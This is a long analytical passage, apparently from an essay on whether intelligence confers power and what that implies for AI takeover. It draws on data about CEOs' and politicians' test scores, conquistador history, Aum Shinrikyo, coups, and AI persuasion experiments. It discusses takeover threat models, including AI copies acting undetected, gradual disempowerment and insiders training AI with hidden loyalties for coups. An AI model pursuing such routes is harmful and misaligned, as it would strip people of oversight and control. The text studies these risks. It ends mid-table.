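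American evidence suggests that the heads of large companies are cleverer than the Swedish scores indicate. According to an abstract reprinted in *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015), Wai and Rindermann found that between 37.5% and 41% of the heads of the 500 largest American companies had attended an elite school, and so were probably in the top 1% for ability. However, a place at such a school can also reflect wealth and family connections. In a 2015 draft, Adams and colleagues note that the heads of large Swedish companies scored below an existing estimate for 12.9 million American managers and administrators, most of them in far more junior jobs. Either the two countries differ considerably or the measures are not comparable.

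A company's results may also be a poor measure of its leader's ability. Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful* describes a study in which Marcus Fitza compared the performance of 1,425 large American firms with simulated data in which chance determined everything. He attributed more than 70% of the apparent effect of chief executives to chance. If he is right, a board would struggle to identify the best leaders even if intelligence made people better at leading.

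### Whether ability levels off among top earners

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the Swedish test scores and wages of about 59,000 men. Ability rose strongly with wages up to roughly €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average, a level about one man in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Ability levelled off less clearly among people in prestigious occupations. One of the researchers suggested that luck and social background probably play a major role at the top (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

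The levelling off may be specific to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for it in Finland, where the military had tested 476,000 men in the relevant age groups. He measured their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, as the Swedish study had. The two countries' results are very similar for the lower 90% of earners. Above that, average ability kept rising with earnings in Finland, and rose faster near the top. Men in the top 1% of earners ranked, on average, at the 80th percentile for cognitive ability, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. The draft is very preliminary, and Terviö could not explain the difference from Sweden.

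The results from the two countries differ on whether the richest men are slightly cleverer than the merely well paid. In both countries, the richest are clearly above average in ability, but few are exceptional. Pay is also only a rough measure of power, since a surgeon may earn more than a general but have far less authority over other people.

### Politicians, and leaders who may be too clever

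Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used the same Swedish tests to study politicians. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman reproduce that study's figures for men in various occupations. The military scored the tests from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
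|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The average member of parliament outscored about three-quarters of Swedish men but scored well below the average doctor. This is direct evidence for LeCun's remark that leaders often have cleverer people working for them. It is weaker evidence about what makes a good leader, because medical schools select students largely on academic results, while voters do not choose politicians that way.

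Very high intelligence might put followers off. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton reported in 2017 that managers with higher IQs got better ratings as leaders up to an IQ of about 120, after which the ratings fell. Their theory was that people find it hard to follow someone whose reasoning is too far above their own. But the ratings measured how the managers came across, not what they achieved. Few people score far above 120, so the evidence that ratings fall is also weaker than the evidence that they rise. An AI that understood its audience could avoid the problem by explaining itself simply.

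### Barak and Edelman on long-range planning

Barak and Edelman use the Swedish figures to support a broader argument about AI. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it will have much advantage in long-term strategy.

Barak and Edelman distinguish work that people can judge when it is finished from strategies that they can judge only years later. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but there is no such test for a plan to dominate a market over the next decade. In weather forecasting, small uncertainties grow until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. They think economies and politics work in much the same way, so extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer.

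Barak and Edelman argue that if an AI with long-term goals tried to take over, its opponents would have AI too, including systems built only for short tasks such as writing code, finding security flaws and predicting the effects of a decision. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI, and expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, if any. They argue that a long-term AI could take control only if it were much more powerful than people who use short-term AI, not just more powerful than people without AI.

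The human chief executive in this story can ask an AI adviser to explain how each step will increase sales or market share. An AI chief executive might have a strategy that no one could explain briefly, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen based on thousands of possible continuations. The company's board would have to trust it blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so.

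Barak and Edelman cite the data on leaders as evidence that extra intelligence does little to improve strategy. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to running companies and countries, leaders should come from the top 0.1% for ability, about three standard deviations above average. The Swedish leaders fall far short of that. Barak and Edelman also think it implausible that companies could do much better by hiring cleverer chief executives, given how much companies already pay them.

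Critics of the essay consider this its weakest point. Leaders also need experience, charisma and luck, and boards do not always choose the best candidate, so leaders would have fairly ordinary scores even if intelligence greatly affected their results. They add that chief executives' high pay might equally be evidence that their abilities matter a great deal.

In the Swedish figures, the average score also rises from 5.8 for heads of the smallest firms to 6.7 for heads of the largest. If intelligence mattered less as plans grew longer, one might expect the opposite, since larger firms involve more people and, presumably, longer plans. Barak and Edelman's comparison between occupations depends on counting doctors and lawyers as short-term planners and politicians as long-term ones. A commenter on their blog objected that scientists often work on ideas that take decades to pay off, while many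 companies care most about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

Another commenter pointed out that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works. It might not need long-range plans. An agent that could not predict the next decade might still win by reacting to each event faster than its opponents, or by taking a series of short steps, such as breaking into computers and stealing money. Barak and Edelman hope that short-term AI would help people secure computer systems against such attacks. This defense works only if the defenders' AI is reliable, and people who depended on it might not notice if it failed or helped the attacker.

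Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that an AI could become extraordinarily good at manipulating people. They note that intelligence is of limited use in getting a dog to give up its bone. But a person can offer the dog meat in exchange, which another dog would hardly think of doing.

Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful actions, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Companies have since used it to train agents that finish software jobs lasting a day or more, though that is still a long way from carrying out a strategy over several years. Barak and Edelman say only that the evidence does not favour the assumptions behind a takeover, not that one is impossible.

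### Why the human range tells us little about superintelligence

Human intelligence varies over a narrow range, like horsepower in a racing league where every car has between 195 and 205. The results in such a league would depend mostly on the drivers, and a statistician would find that horsepower hardly mattered. But nobody could predict from those results whether a car with 2,000 horsepower would win every race or leave the track at the first bend.

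The Swedish tests don't even cover the full human range. The top score of 9 includes everyone more than about 1.75 standard deviations above average, so a clever lawyer and a mathematical genius can get the same mark. An average on this scale would therefore hardly show whether genius brings power.

Selection also makes the effect of intelligence look smaller. Suppose that suitability for a top job depends on many traits, each following a bell curve, and that intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 with overall suitability. Intelligence then accounts for about 6% of the differences in suitability. The best-suited 1 in 10,000 people will average about 4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability but only about 1 above it in intelligence, because 0.25 × 4 = 1. That is close to the figure in the Swedish data. Yet the returns to intelligence never diminish in this example, because each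 extra point adds as much to a genius's suitability as to anyone else's.

The same example shows that the human data are of little use for extrapolation. A person who was average in every other respect would have to be 16 standard deviations above average in intelligence to be as suitable as the people selected. No human has come near that, so nobody knows whether the relationship would continue that far. It might flatten out, as Barak and Edelman expect, or become steeper if a sufficiently intelligent agent could find substitutes for the charisma and connections it lacked.

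Many clever people also do not want power. In statistics on who holds office, a physicist who never wanted to be president looks the same as someone who tried and failed. High scorers do stand out in work that relies more directly on understanding. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7% of men with the top score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with fewer than 1% of those who scored below the median. An AI that wanted power might use the same ability to pursue it.

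Finally, a person cannot be copied. Even a brilliant chief executive can attend only one meeting at a time and must leave most of the work to others, so it matters greatly whether they trust her. A reader who replied to Patel's essay imagined thousands of nearly identical AIs pursuing the same goals and argued that people might be unable to stop them or even detect what they were doing. The reader added that one AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Such combinations are rare in humans. If three abilities were unrelated, only one person in a million would be in the top 1% for all of them, but a company could try to train one system in all three.

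These objections weaken the critics' evidence, but they do not show that a superintelligence would gain power. The careers of human leaders still give one reason to doubt that it would. A chief executive holds office because a board appointed her, and a president because voters and officials accept the result of an election. An AI would have to get such authority from people or do without it. Conquerors have sometimes taken power without it through cunning, but they usually had weapons and allies too.

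### Clever individuals and clever nations

Patel argues that intelligence matters more for societies than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does. The proposed explanation is that a person's intelligence also benefits other people. Cleverer societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complicated as making computer chips. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire.

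The figures for nations are much less reliable than those for Swedish conscripts. The psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen assembled the best-known collection. They had no test results for many countries and used the scores of neighbouring countries instead. Other estimates came from small or unrepresentative groups. The psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues argued that Lynn and Vanhanen had made their averages for African countries too low by leaving out many samples with higher scores.

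Some economists prefer international school tests, which use larger and better samples. Countries with higher scores on these tests also tend to be richer, but wealth can raise scores by paying for schools, food and medicine. IQ scores rose substantially in many countries during the twentieth century, too quickly for genetic change to explain. Averages can also make a relationship look stronger than it is for individuals, since good and bad luck partly cancel out across millions of people. The strong correlation between nations therefore does not by itself establish that intelligence spreads benefits in the way Jones describes.

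A large number of AI copies working together resembles a nation more than one unlucky inventor. So even if Patel is right, his contrast between the two supports a fear about AI that his remarks about physicists seemed to dispel.

### Automated firms as competitors

Patel expects the competition to come from automated firms, and considers this more likely than a single AI outthinking humanity. Such a firm would need only better products or lower prices than its rivals, not a brilliant long-term plan.

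An owner might keep formal control of an automated firm while leaving more and more decisions to the AI, because firms that insisted on human approval would be slower. This differs from LeCun's picture of a clever assistant who never replaces the boss. If owners across the economy did the same, the result could be gradual disempowerment. Each firm might obey the law, so there would be no violations to detect or punish. AI's record in real markets is better evidence of how likely this is than the test scores of Swedish executives.

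Running a firm would also give an AI some authority. The law already lets companies own property, sign contracts, hold bank accounts and employ people, so an AI that ran one could do these things through it without winning a vote. Its power would still depend on customers, courts and a government that could tax the firm or shut it down. These are real constraints, but a government that relied on automated firms for most of its revenue might find it expensive to restrain them.

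## Small groups that conquered or tried to overthrow larger societies

Chief executives and politicians gain power under rules that most people around them accept. An AI that attempted a takeover would break those rules, so small groups that attacked much larger societies may be a closer comparison. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three such groups from the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo argues that each conqueror began with a tiny fraction of his opponents' people and wealth, and that his technology and cunning were better than theirs, but not vastly better. If he is right, an AI might not need godlike abilities to take over the world.

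| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | An empire of several million people | A much bigger empire | Several rich states with cannons of their own |
| Years | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| Epidemic | During the war | Before the invasion | None that helped him |
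| Gains | The Aztec capital, then the region | The whole empire | Strategic ports |

### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés landed in April 1519 with his men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He was defying the governor of Cuba, and he disabled his ships so nobody could desert. His target was the Aztec empire, whose capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 inhabitants.

Cortés nearly failed within months. According to HistoryNet, he marched inland with 300 Spaniards and ran into the army of Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had been fighting the Aztecs for almost sixty years. Crossbows and guns kept the Tlaxcalans at a distance, but after several battles 50 Spaniards were dead and most of the rest were wounded. The Spaniards' porters could have carried enough ammunition for only 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting.

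The Tlaxcalans then chose to stop fighting the Spaniards and ally with them. The Aztecs had encircled the Tlaxcalans and were winning over or conquering their allies, and one Tlaxcalan ruler stood to lose influence if his rival's son defeated the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans had also noticed that Spanish weapons could open gaps in a line of soldiers. The Spaniards were too few to exploit these gaps, but a Tlaxcalan army could. The alliance added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to Cortés's force, according to Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*.

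The allies entered Tenochtitlan in November. In the traditional story, Cortés seized the emperor, Moctezuma, a week later and ruled through him for months. Townsend (2003) doubts this in *Burying the White Gods*. The Spaniards relied on the city for food and had only one translator. Cortés also had a legal reason to claim early control, because the Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. She thinks Cortés arrested Moctezuma only in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés.

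Cortés defeated that force and recruited its survivors, but the people of Tenochtitlan rose against him. The Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, and smallpox spread through the region. In May 1521 Cortés began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that the city had to bring in food and drinking water. Whoever controlled the lake and causeways could therefore starve it. Tenochtitlan surrendered on 13 August.

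### Whose victory it was

Spaniards made up less than 1% of the besiegers of Tenochtitlán, the historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Most of the others were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and most had been Aztec subjects. Restall therefore rejects the idea that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire. He also argues that the conquest was not over in 1521, when two local city-states were better placed than the Spaniards to dominate the region. Campaigns in and around the old empire continued for another 26 years.

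Kirkus Reviews' *Matthew Restall* reports Restall's estimates that local soldiers fighting the Aztecs outnumbered the Spaniards 200 to 1, and that the combined force was four to five times as large as the Aztec one. With 1,000 Spaniards, that would mean about 200,000 attackers and 40,000 to 50,000 defenders. Kokotajlo gives the defenders 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, which would make the sides more equal. Under either set of figures, the final siege was not a case of a tiny army beating a huge one. The surprising part is how so few Spaniards came to be in charge afterwards.

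Restall gives Cortés little credit even for leading the alliance. Cañizares-Esguerra summarises Restall's case in a review of his book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, published under the same title. Cortés had been a follower in the conquest of Cuba, and his later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly. The Tlaxcalans chose his route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city that had recently deserted them for the Aztecs. Cañizares-Esguerra accepts much of this but objects that Restall blames only the Spaniards for the war's cruelty, although local lords organised massacres too. Another reviewer complained in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004) that an earlier book by Restall sometimes attacked myths that few readers still believed.

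Townsend agrees that the Spaniards could not have won without allies, but she thinks technology kept the allies loyal. On open ground, armoured horsemen could burn a town before its warriors could stop them, and towns that sided with the Aztecs learned this quickly. Ships mattered even more because they let local leaders see that the Spaniards had a large society behind them. Seven ships arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521.

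In late June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and sacrificed them at the main temple, and tens of thousands of the Spaniards' allies went home. Restall and Townsend explain the allies' return differently. Restall writes that they came back in July, when the starving defenders were retreating into one district. Townsend puts more weight on news that another ship had brought gunpowder and crossbows. Either way, the allies seem to have been judging which side would win, and a coalition of this kind can collapse after a single defeat and re-form when good news arrives.

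### Pizarro in Peru

An epidemic, probably smallpox, reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his chosen heir, and two of the emperor's surviving sons fought a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa had just won that war when Pizarro arrived in 1532.

Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor Atahualpa by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him hostage. Atahualpa's army held back, perhaps because the Spanish weapons were unfamiliar and an attack might have cost the emperor his life. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months. He eventually had Atahualpa killed, allied with some of the Inca generals and occupied the capital, Cuzco.

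The Spaniards next ruled through another Inca prince, Manco, until he escaped and led a rebellion. His forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews recent books that tell this story differently. One, by Alan Covey, emphasises the Andean soldiers who fought beside the various Spanish factions. It also describes how Incas narrowed the technological gap during the war by capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

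Deceit was more important here than in Mexico, and it worked largely because so many people obeyed one man. A modern government has deputies and rules of succession, so an attacker would gain less by kidnapping its leader. But a state that ran its army, payments and communications through one AI system would again give an attacker a single target.

### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Portugal was a small, poor kingdom, but it came to dominate the Indian Ocean between Vasco da Gama's arrival in India in 1498 and Albuquerque's death in 1515, according to The Diplomat's *How Portugal Forged an Empire in Asia* (2019). Albuquerque helped the king devise a plan to seize the ports that controlled trade. By Kokotajlo's account, Albuquerque had largely carried out the plan by 1513, though he was usually outnumbered and sometimes faced more cannons than he had. He had better ships and probably better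 armour, and he found allies by exploiting local conflicts. The Portuguese had also spent about a century capturing ports and building forts along the African coast.

Of the three, Albuquerque best supports Kokotajlo's argument, because neither an epidemic nor unfamiliarity with guns can explain his victories. But he was attempting much less than the other two. Jason Sharman of Cambridge University argues in his book *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. According to Hoopla's summary, they deferred to strong Asian and African states and dominated the sea by default, since the great land powers cared little about war and trade there. StrategyPage adds that in Asia and Africa they mostly held small coastal settlements.

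In Sharman's account, Albuquerque took something valuable that the strongest states were not trying hard to keep. An AI might also gain a lot where governments pay little attention, but those gains would be poor evidence that it could beat those governments in a war they took seriously.

### The objection from disease

Barnett, the AI researcher who argues that differing aims need not lead to conflict, objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease, the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Diseases from Europe and Asia killed a large share of the native population, while most Europeans had some immunity. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than the Incas' or Aztecs', because Africans were already immune to these diseases and tropical diseases killed the invaders.

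Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that the Spaniards were still vastly outnumbered after the epidemics. If a small force defeated a society 10,000 times its size after disease had removed 90% of that society's strength, it would still have beaten the equivalent of a society 1,000 times its size. Barnett replied that a society does not lose strength in proportion to deaths. If most of its officials and commanders die within a few months, the survivors may be unable to act together at all.

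Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. One of his reasons was that Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. Townsend disputes that he ruled during those months, since she thinks he was a guest for most of that time. Kokotajlo had drawn on William Prescott's histories from the 1840s, and Dyck describes how recent scholars have broken with Prescott's picture of a few bold Europeans overcoming an empire.

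The order of events still partly supports Kokotajlo. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala in 1519, before the epidemic, and smallpox killed Tlaxcalans as well as Aztecs. The case for disease is stronger in Peru, because the epidemic set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Civil wars are common, so he might have found another divided empire without an epidemic, but he would have needed the empire to be divided.

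### Experience, knowledge and intelligence

Nobody in this dispute argues that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they defeated. Townsend traces the technology gap to farming. People in Eurasia had protein-rich crops such as wheat and peas early on, so they settled and multiplied sooner and had longer to develop metalworking and ships. In Mexico, people took thousands of years to breed maize from a wild grass with tiny seeds.

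The Aztecs understood the threat from the Spaniards and responded intelligently, but they lacked the means to stop it. Moctezuma posted lookouts after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, and later sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats. His messengers followed the Spaniards from town to town. Aztec warriors made longer spears to use against cavalry and steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim at them. When they captured a cannon, they had no powder or training to use it, so they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from getting it back.

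This fits the critics' view that power comes from tools, allies and accumulated knowledge. But it also means that a group can bring down an empire without being cleverer than its rulers, so it gives little reason to feel safe from a group that is cleverer.

Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards had better strategy and diplomacy as well as better technology. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the Spaniards' skill to experience. They had already invaded the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, and Pizarro had consulted Cortés, whereas the Incas had not heard what happened to the Aztecs. However, his thought experiment leaves out the ships that brought the Spaniards horses and gunpowder from overseas. Without those supplies, the 500 warriors might have failed even with Cortés's experience.

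Local people could also use experience against the invaders. According to the New York Review of Books, Paquiquineo spent four years in Cuba before the Spaniards took him to Virginia in 1570 as translator for a Jesuit mission. He waited until the mission's boats had left, then led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans. King Philip II cancelled further exploration of that coast.

Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the same benefits that experience gave the Spaniards. An AI might also have something close to experience, because it could have read accounts of most recorded wars, frauds and negotiations, while no government has dealt with a superintelligence. Townsend describes a similar imbalance in 1520, when Europeans were already exhibiting Aztec art in Brussels and the Aztecs did not yet know what to call the Spaniards. People today are better placed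 than the Aztecs because they can study an AI before it has any power.

### Divided societies

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as mainly a matter of persuading people to obey. A conqueror grows by winning a battle, gaining allies and using them in the next battle, so he never has to be stronger than everyone else at once. Kokotajlo is arguing against the common assumption in discussions of AI that an agent must be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over.

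A small group's conquest of a larger society depends on divisions within that society. Gardiner argues that the Aztecs ruled most of their subjects loosely, leaving local governments in place and relying on fear of their army. This required few resources and worked for decades, but it gave subject peoples little reason to stay loyal when the army began to look beatable.

Tlaxcala's choice to ally with Spain was reasonable given what its rulers knew. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that Mexican states usually taxed those they defeated without taking over their politics or religion. The Tlaxcalans therefore did not expect the alliance to lead to the direct rule that Spain later imposed. They kept partial autonomy for the rest of the century, but they could not remove the power they had helped create.

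The Tlaxcalans could probably have stopped Cortés in September 1519 by refusing to cooperate with him. They joined him because they feared the Aztecs, their old enemy, more than the unfamiliar Spaniards. Governments and companies competing over AI could make the same mistake if each saw a powerful system mainly as a weapon against its rivals. If an AI were losing, its human allies might still abandon it, as Cortés's allies did in June 1521, unless it could bring in reinforcements. Cortés's reinforcements came by ship, while an AI could copy itself if it had somewhere to run the copies.

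### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had to operate inside a modern state, unlike the conquerors, who came from outside the societies they attacked and had no police force looking for them. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and wanted to rule Japan. Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament in 1990, and all lost. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some trained scientists. It tried for years to make weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Its worst attack, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but came nowhere near overthrowing the government.

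Aum's weapons projects suffered partly because of how the group was organised. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and found that the group's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons projects but distorted how members developed and assessed them. Asahara gave important jobs to devoted followers rather than the best-qualified people, and subordinates had little reason to tell him that a project was failing. Secrecy also kept Aum from asking outside specialists for help.

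Its scientists also lacked the tacit knowledge that people gain by working beside experts, which a degree and a library did not replace. The stranded explorers had a similar problem. An AI adviser could report failures honestly and explain a great deal, but experiments are needed to find out whether it can pass on practical skill to a beginner.

Aum's own failings did more to stop it than the police did. In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was preparing a case against the group, along with his wife and baby son. The police took almost six years to solve the crime. Aum had legal status as a religious organisation, and officials were wary of appearing to persecute it. When the police finally planned large raids in March 1995, Aum learned of them and attacked the subway to disrupt them. The raids went ahead two days later, and the police arrested Asahara in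 May.

Japan stopped Aum only after the group had killed several times, as the !Kung did with their killers. Japan withstood the delay because Aum carried out its plans badly. A more competent group with the same head start might have done far more harm before anyone intervened, so the case gives little assurance that the police would stop a superintelligence in time. It is better evidence that a group can have money, education and determination and still lack the power to destroy a society.

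### Coups and the need for cooperation

Coup leaders already hold positions inside the state, but they still need soldiers and officials to obey them. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and security service tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The soldiers did not stop 190 members from voting to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

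Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts, a leader no longer has to persuade people to do it. The leader would still need helpers to dominate others for long, as Hart observed, but those helpers could be machines that never refuse orders.

A small group might use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state might have military AI systems built to obey him personally rather than the law. An insider at an AI company might secretly train a system to serve him while it appeared to behave normally. Since AI helps to build later AI, that system could pass the hidden loyalty to its successors, and governments might then install them in their armies without knowing about it. A small group might also keep the best systems to itself and use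 them to plan, develop weapons or break into other people's computers. The plotters in these scenarios are mostly heads of state, military commanders and leaders of AI companies, who would already have power.

A coup might require automating only part of an army, because plotters rarely have to defeat all of it. They need one force that will act and enough others to stand aside. Human soldiers would still be an obstacle, since they make up most of today's armies, hold most of the weapons and can refuse orders. A government would need years to replace them, and legislators and officers would have time to object.

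AI could also make coups harder. A human soldier may obey an illegal order because he is afraid, ambitious or confused about who is in charge. A system trained to refuse such orders would have none of these weaknesses, and every copy would refuse. This is a good reason to build such systems, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, along with checks for hidden loyalties and shared access to powerful models. But this protection would depend on who trains the systems and whether anyone else can inspect them. A single hidden change could corrupt an entire automated army, while a plotter has to win over human officers one by one.

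Someone who seized power would still have to govern. Workers could strike, taxpayers could refuse to pay and other countries could cut off trade. Those threats would be weaker if AI had already taken over most work, as it would have under gradual disempowerment.

The argument is about people using AI to seize power, so it does not require a superintelligence with aims of its own. It still bears on premise 3, because if machines replaced the soldiers and officials who can now protect a society by refusing orders, that protection would be gone whether the orders came from a president or from the machines themselves. The argument requires only that AI be a competent and obedient substitute for people, not a brilliant strategist.

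### The expeditions nobody remembers

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked his conquerors because they won. He replied that three such successes from the same part of Europe within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar story from the same period, and went looking for one. He had not heard of Albuquerque until the morning he began writing.

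The successful prediction is some evidence, but he was looking for a conqueror who had won, so his search would miss those who lost. When an audience member at his later talk asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same.

Two of the books that Dyck reviews describe other failures. One is about Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the Mexican war who set out in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of the Indigenous people he had forced to come with him died in the snow of the Andes, and when he got across, he found that a rival Spaniard had arrived first. The other is about the Welsers, a German banking family whose rule over Venezuela lasted only from 1528 to 1556. Alvarado had much the same weapons and experience as the famous conquerors,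 so those advantages cannot have been enough by themselves.

Estimating how often small groups succeed would require a list of every attempt. Political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne came closer to this for coups, counting 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Their list leaves out plots that the authorities discovered early or the plotters abandoned, so the true success rate must be lower. No comparable list exists for conquests by small expeditions.

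A complete list of such attempts would probably make any single one look much less likely to succeed, but the overall danger could still be large if there were many attempts. If each had a 5% chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is 64%. Townsend similarly thinks that if Cortés had died in 1519, another expedition would soon have followed and conquered Mexico.

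## Experiments on AI persuasion, strategy and coordination

Cortés had to win allies, outmanoeuvre his enemies and hold a shaky coalition together. An AI attempting a takeover would need similar abilities, and researchers can test them one at a time in experiments. Histories of conquest tend to leave out failures, but researchers who publish their plans in advance have to report them. But people in these experiments risked only a few pounds or a game of chess, so they had far less reason to resist than people facing a takeover would.

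### Chatbots and political opinions

In the largest persuasion experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

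Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points, so doubling the average effect would take nearly a millionfold increase. The later stages of training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because the company had trained the newer one differently. The researchers also improved a small open model by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive AI without one of the most capable models.

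Giving the models information about a participant's views and background raised their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Instructions to reframe an issue in moral terms, or to draw people out about their own experience, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. These results are some evidence against the fear that an AI would persuade people by finding each person's psychological weaknesses, at least with the models of early 2025.

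The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Automated checks, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, instructions to use facts lowered that share from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. Lying does not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make up information persuaded people no better than one without that instruction. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

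Elections are a harder test of AI persuasion, because many voters already have firm loyalties. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments during the 2024 American presidential campaign and the 2025 Canadian and Polish campaigns, and published the results in *Nature* as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned people to a short conversation with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed preferences more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained over a month later. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so real campaigns might produce different results. It also quotes two commentators who worried that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to be truthful.

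### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, which neither of the previous experiments did. Its four trials included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

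The human persuaders were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the questions themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

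| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
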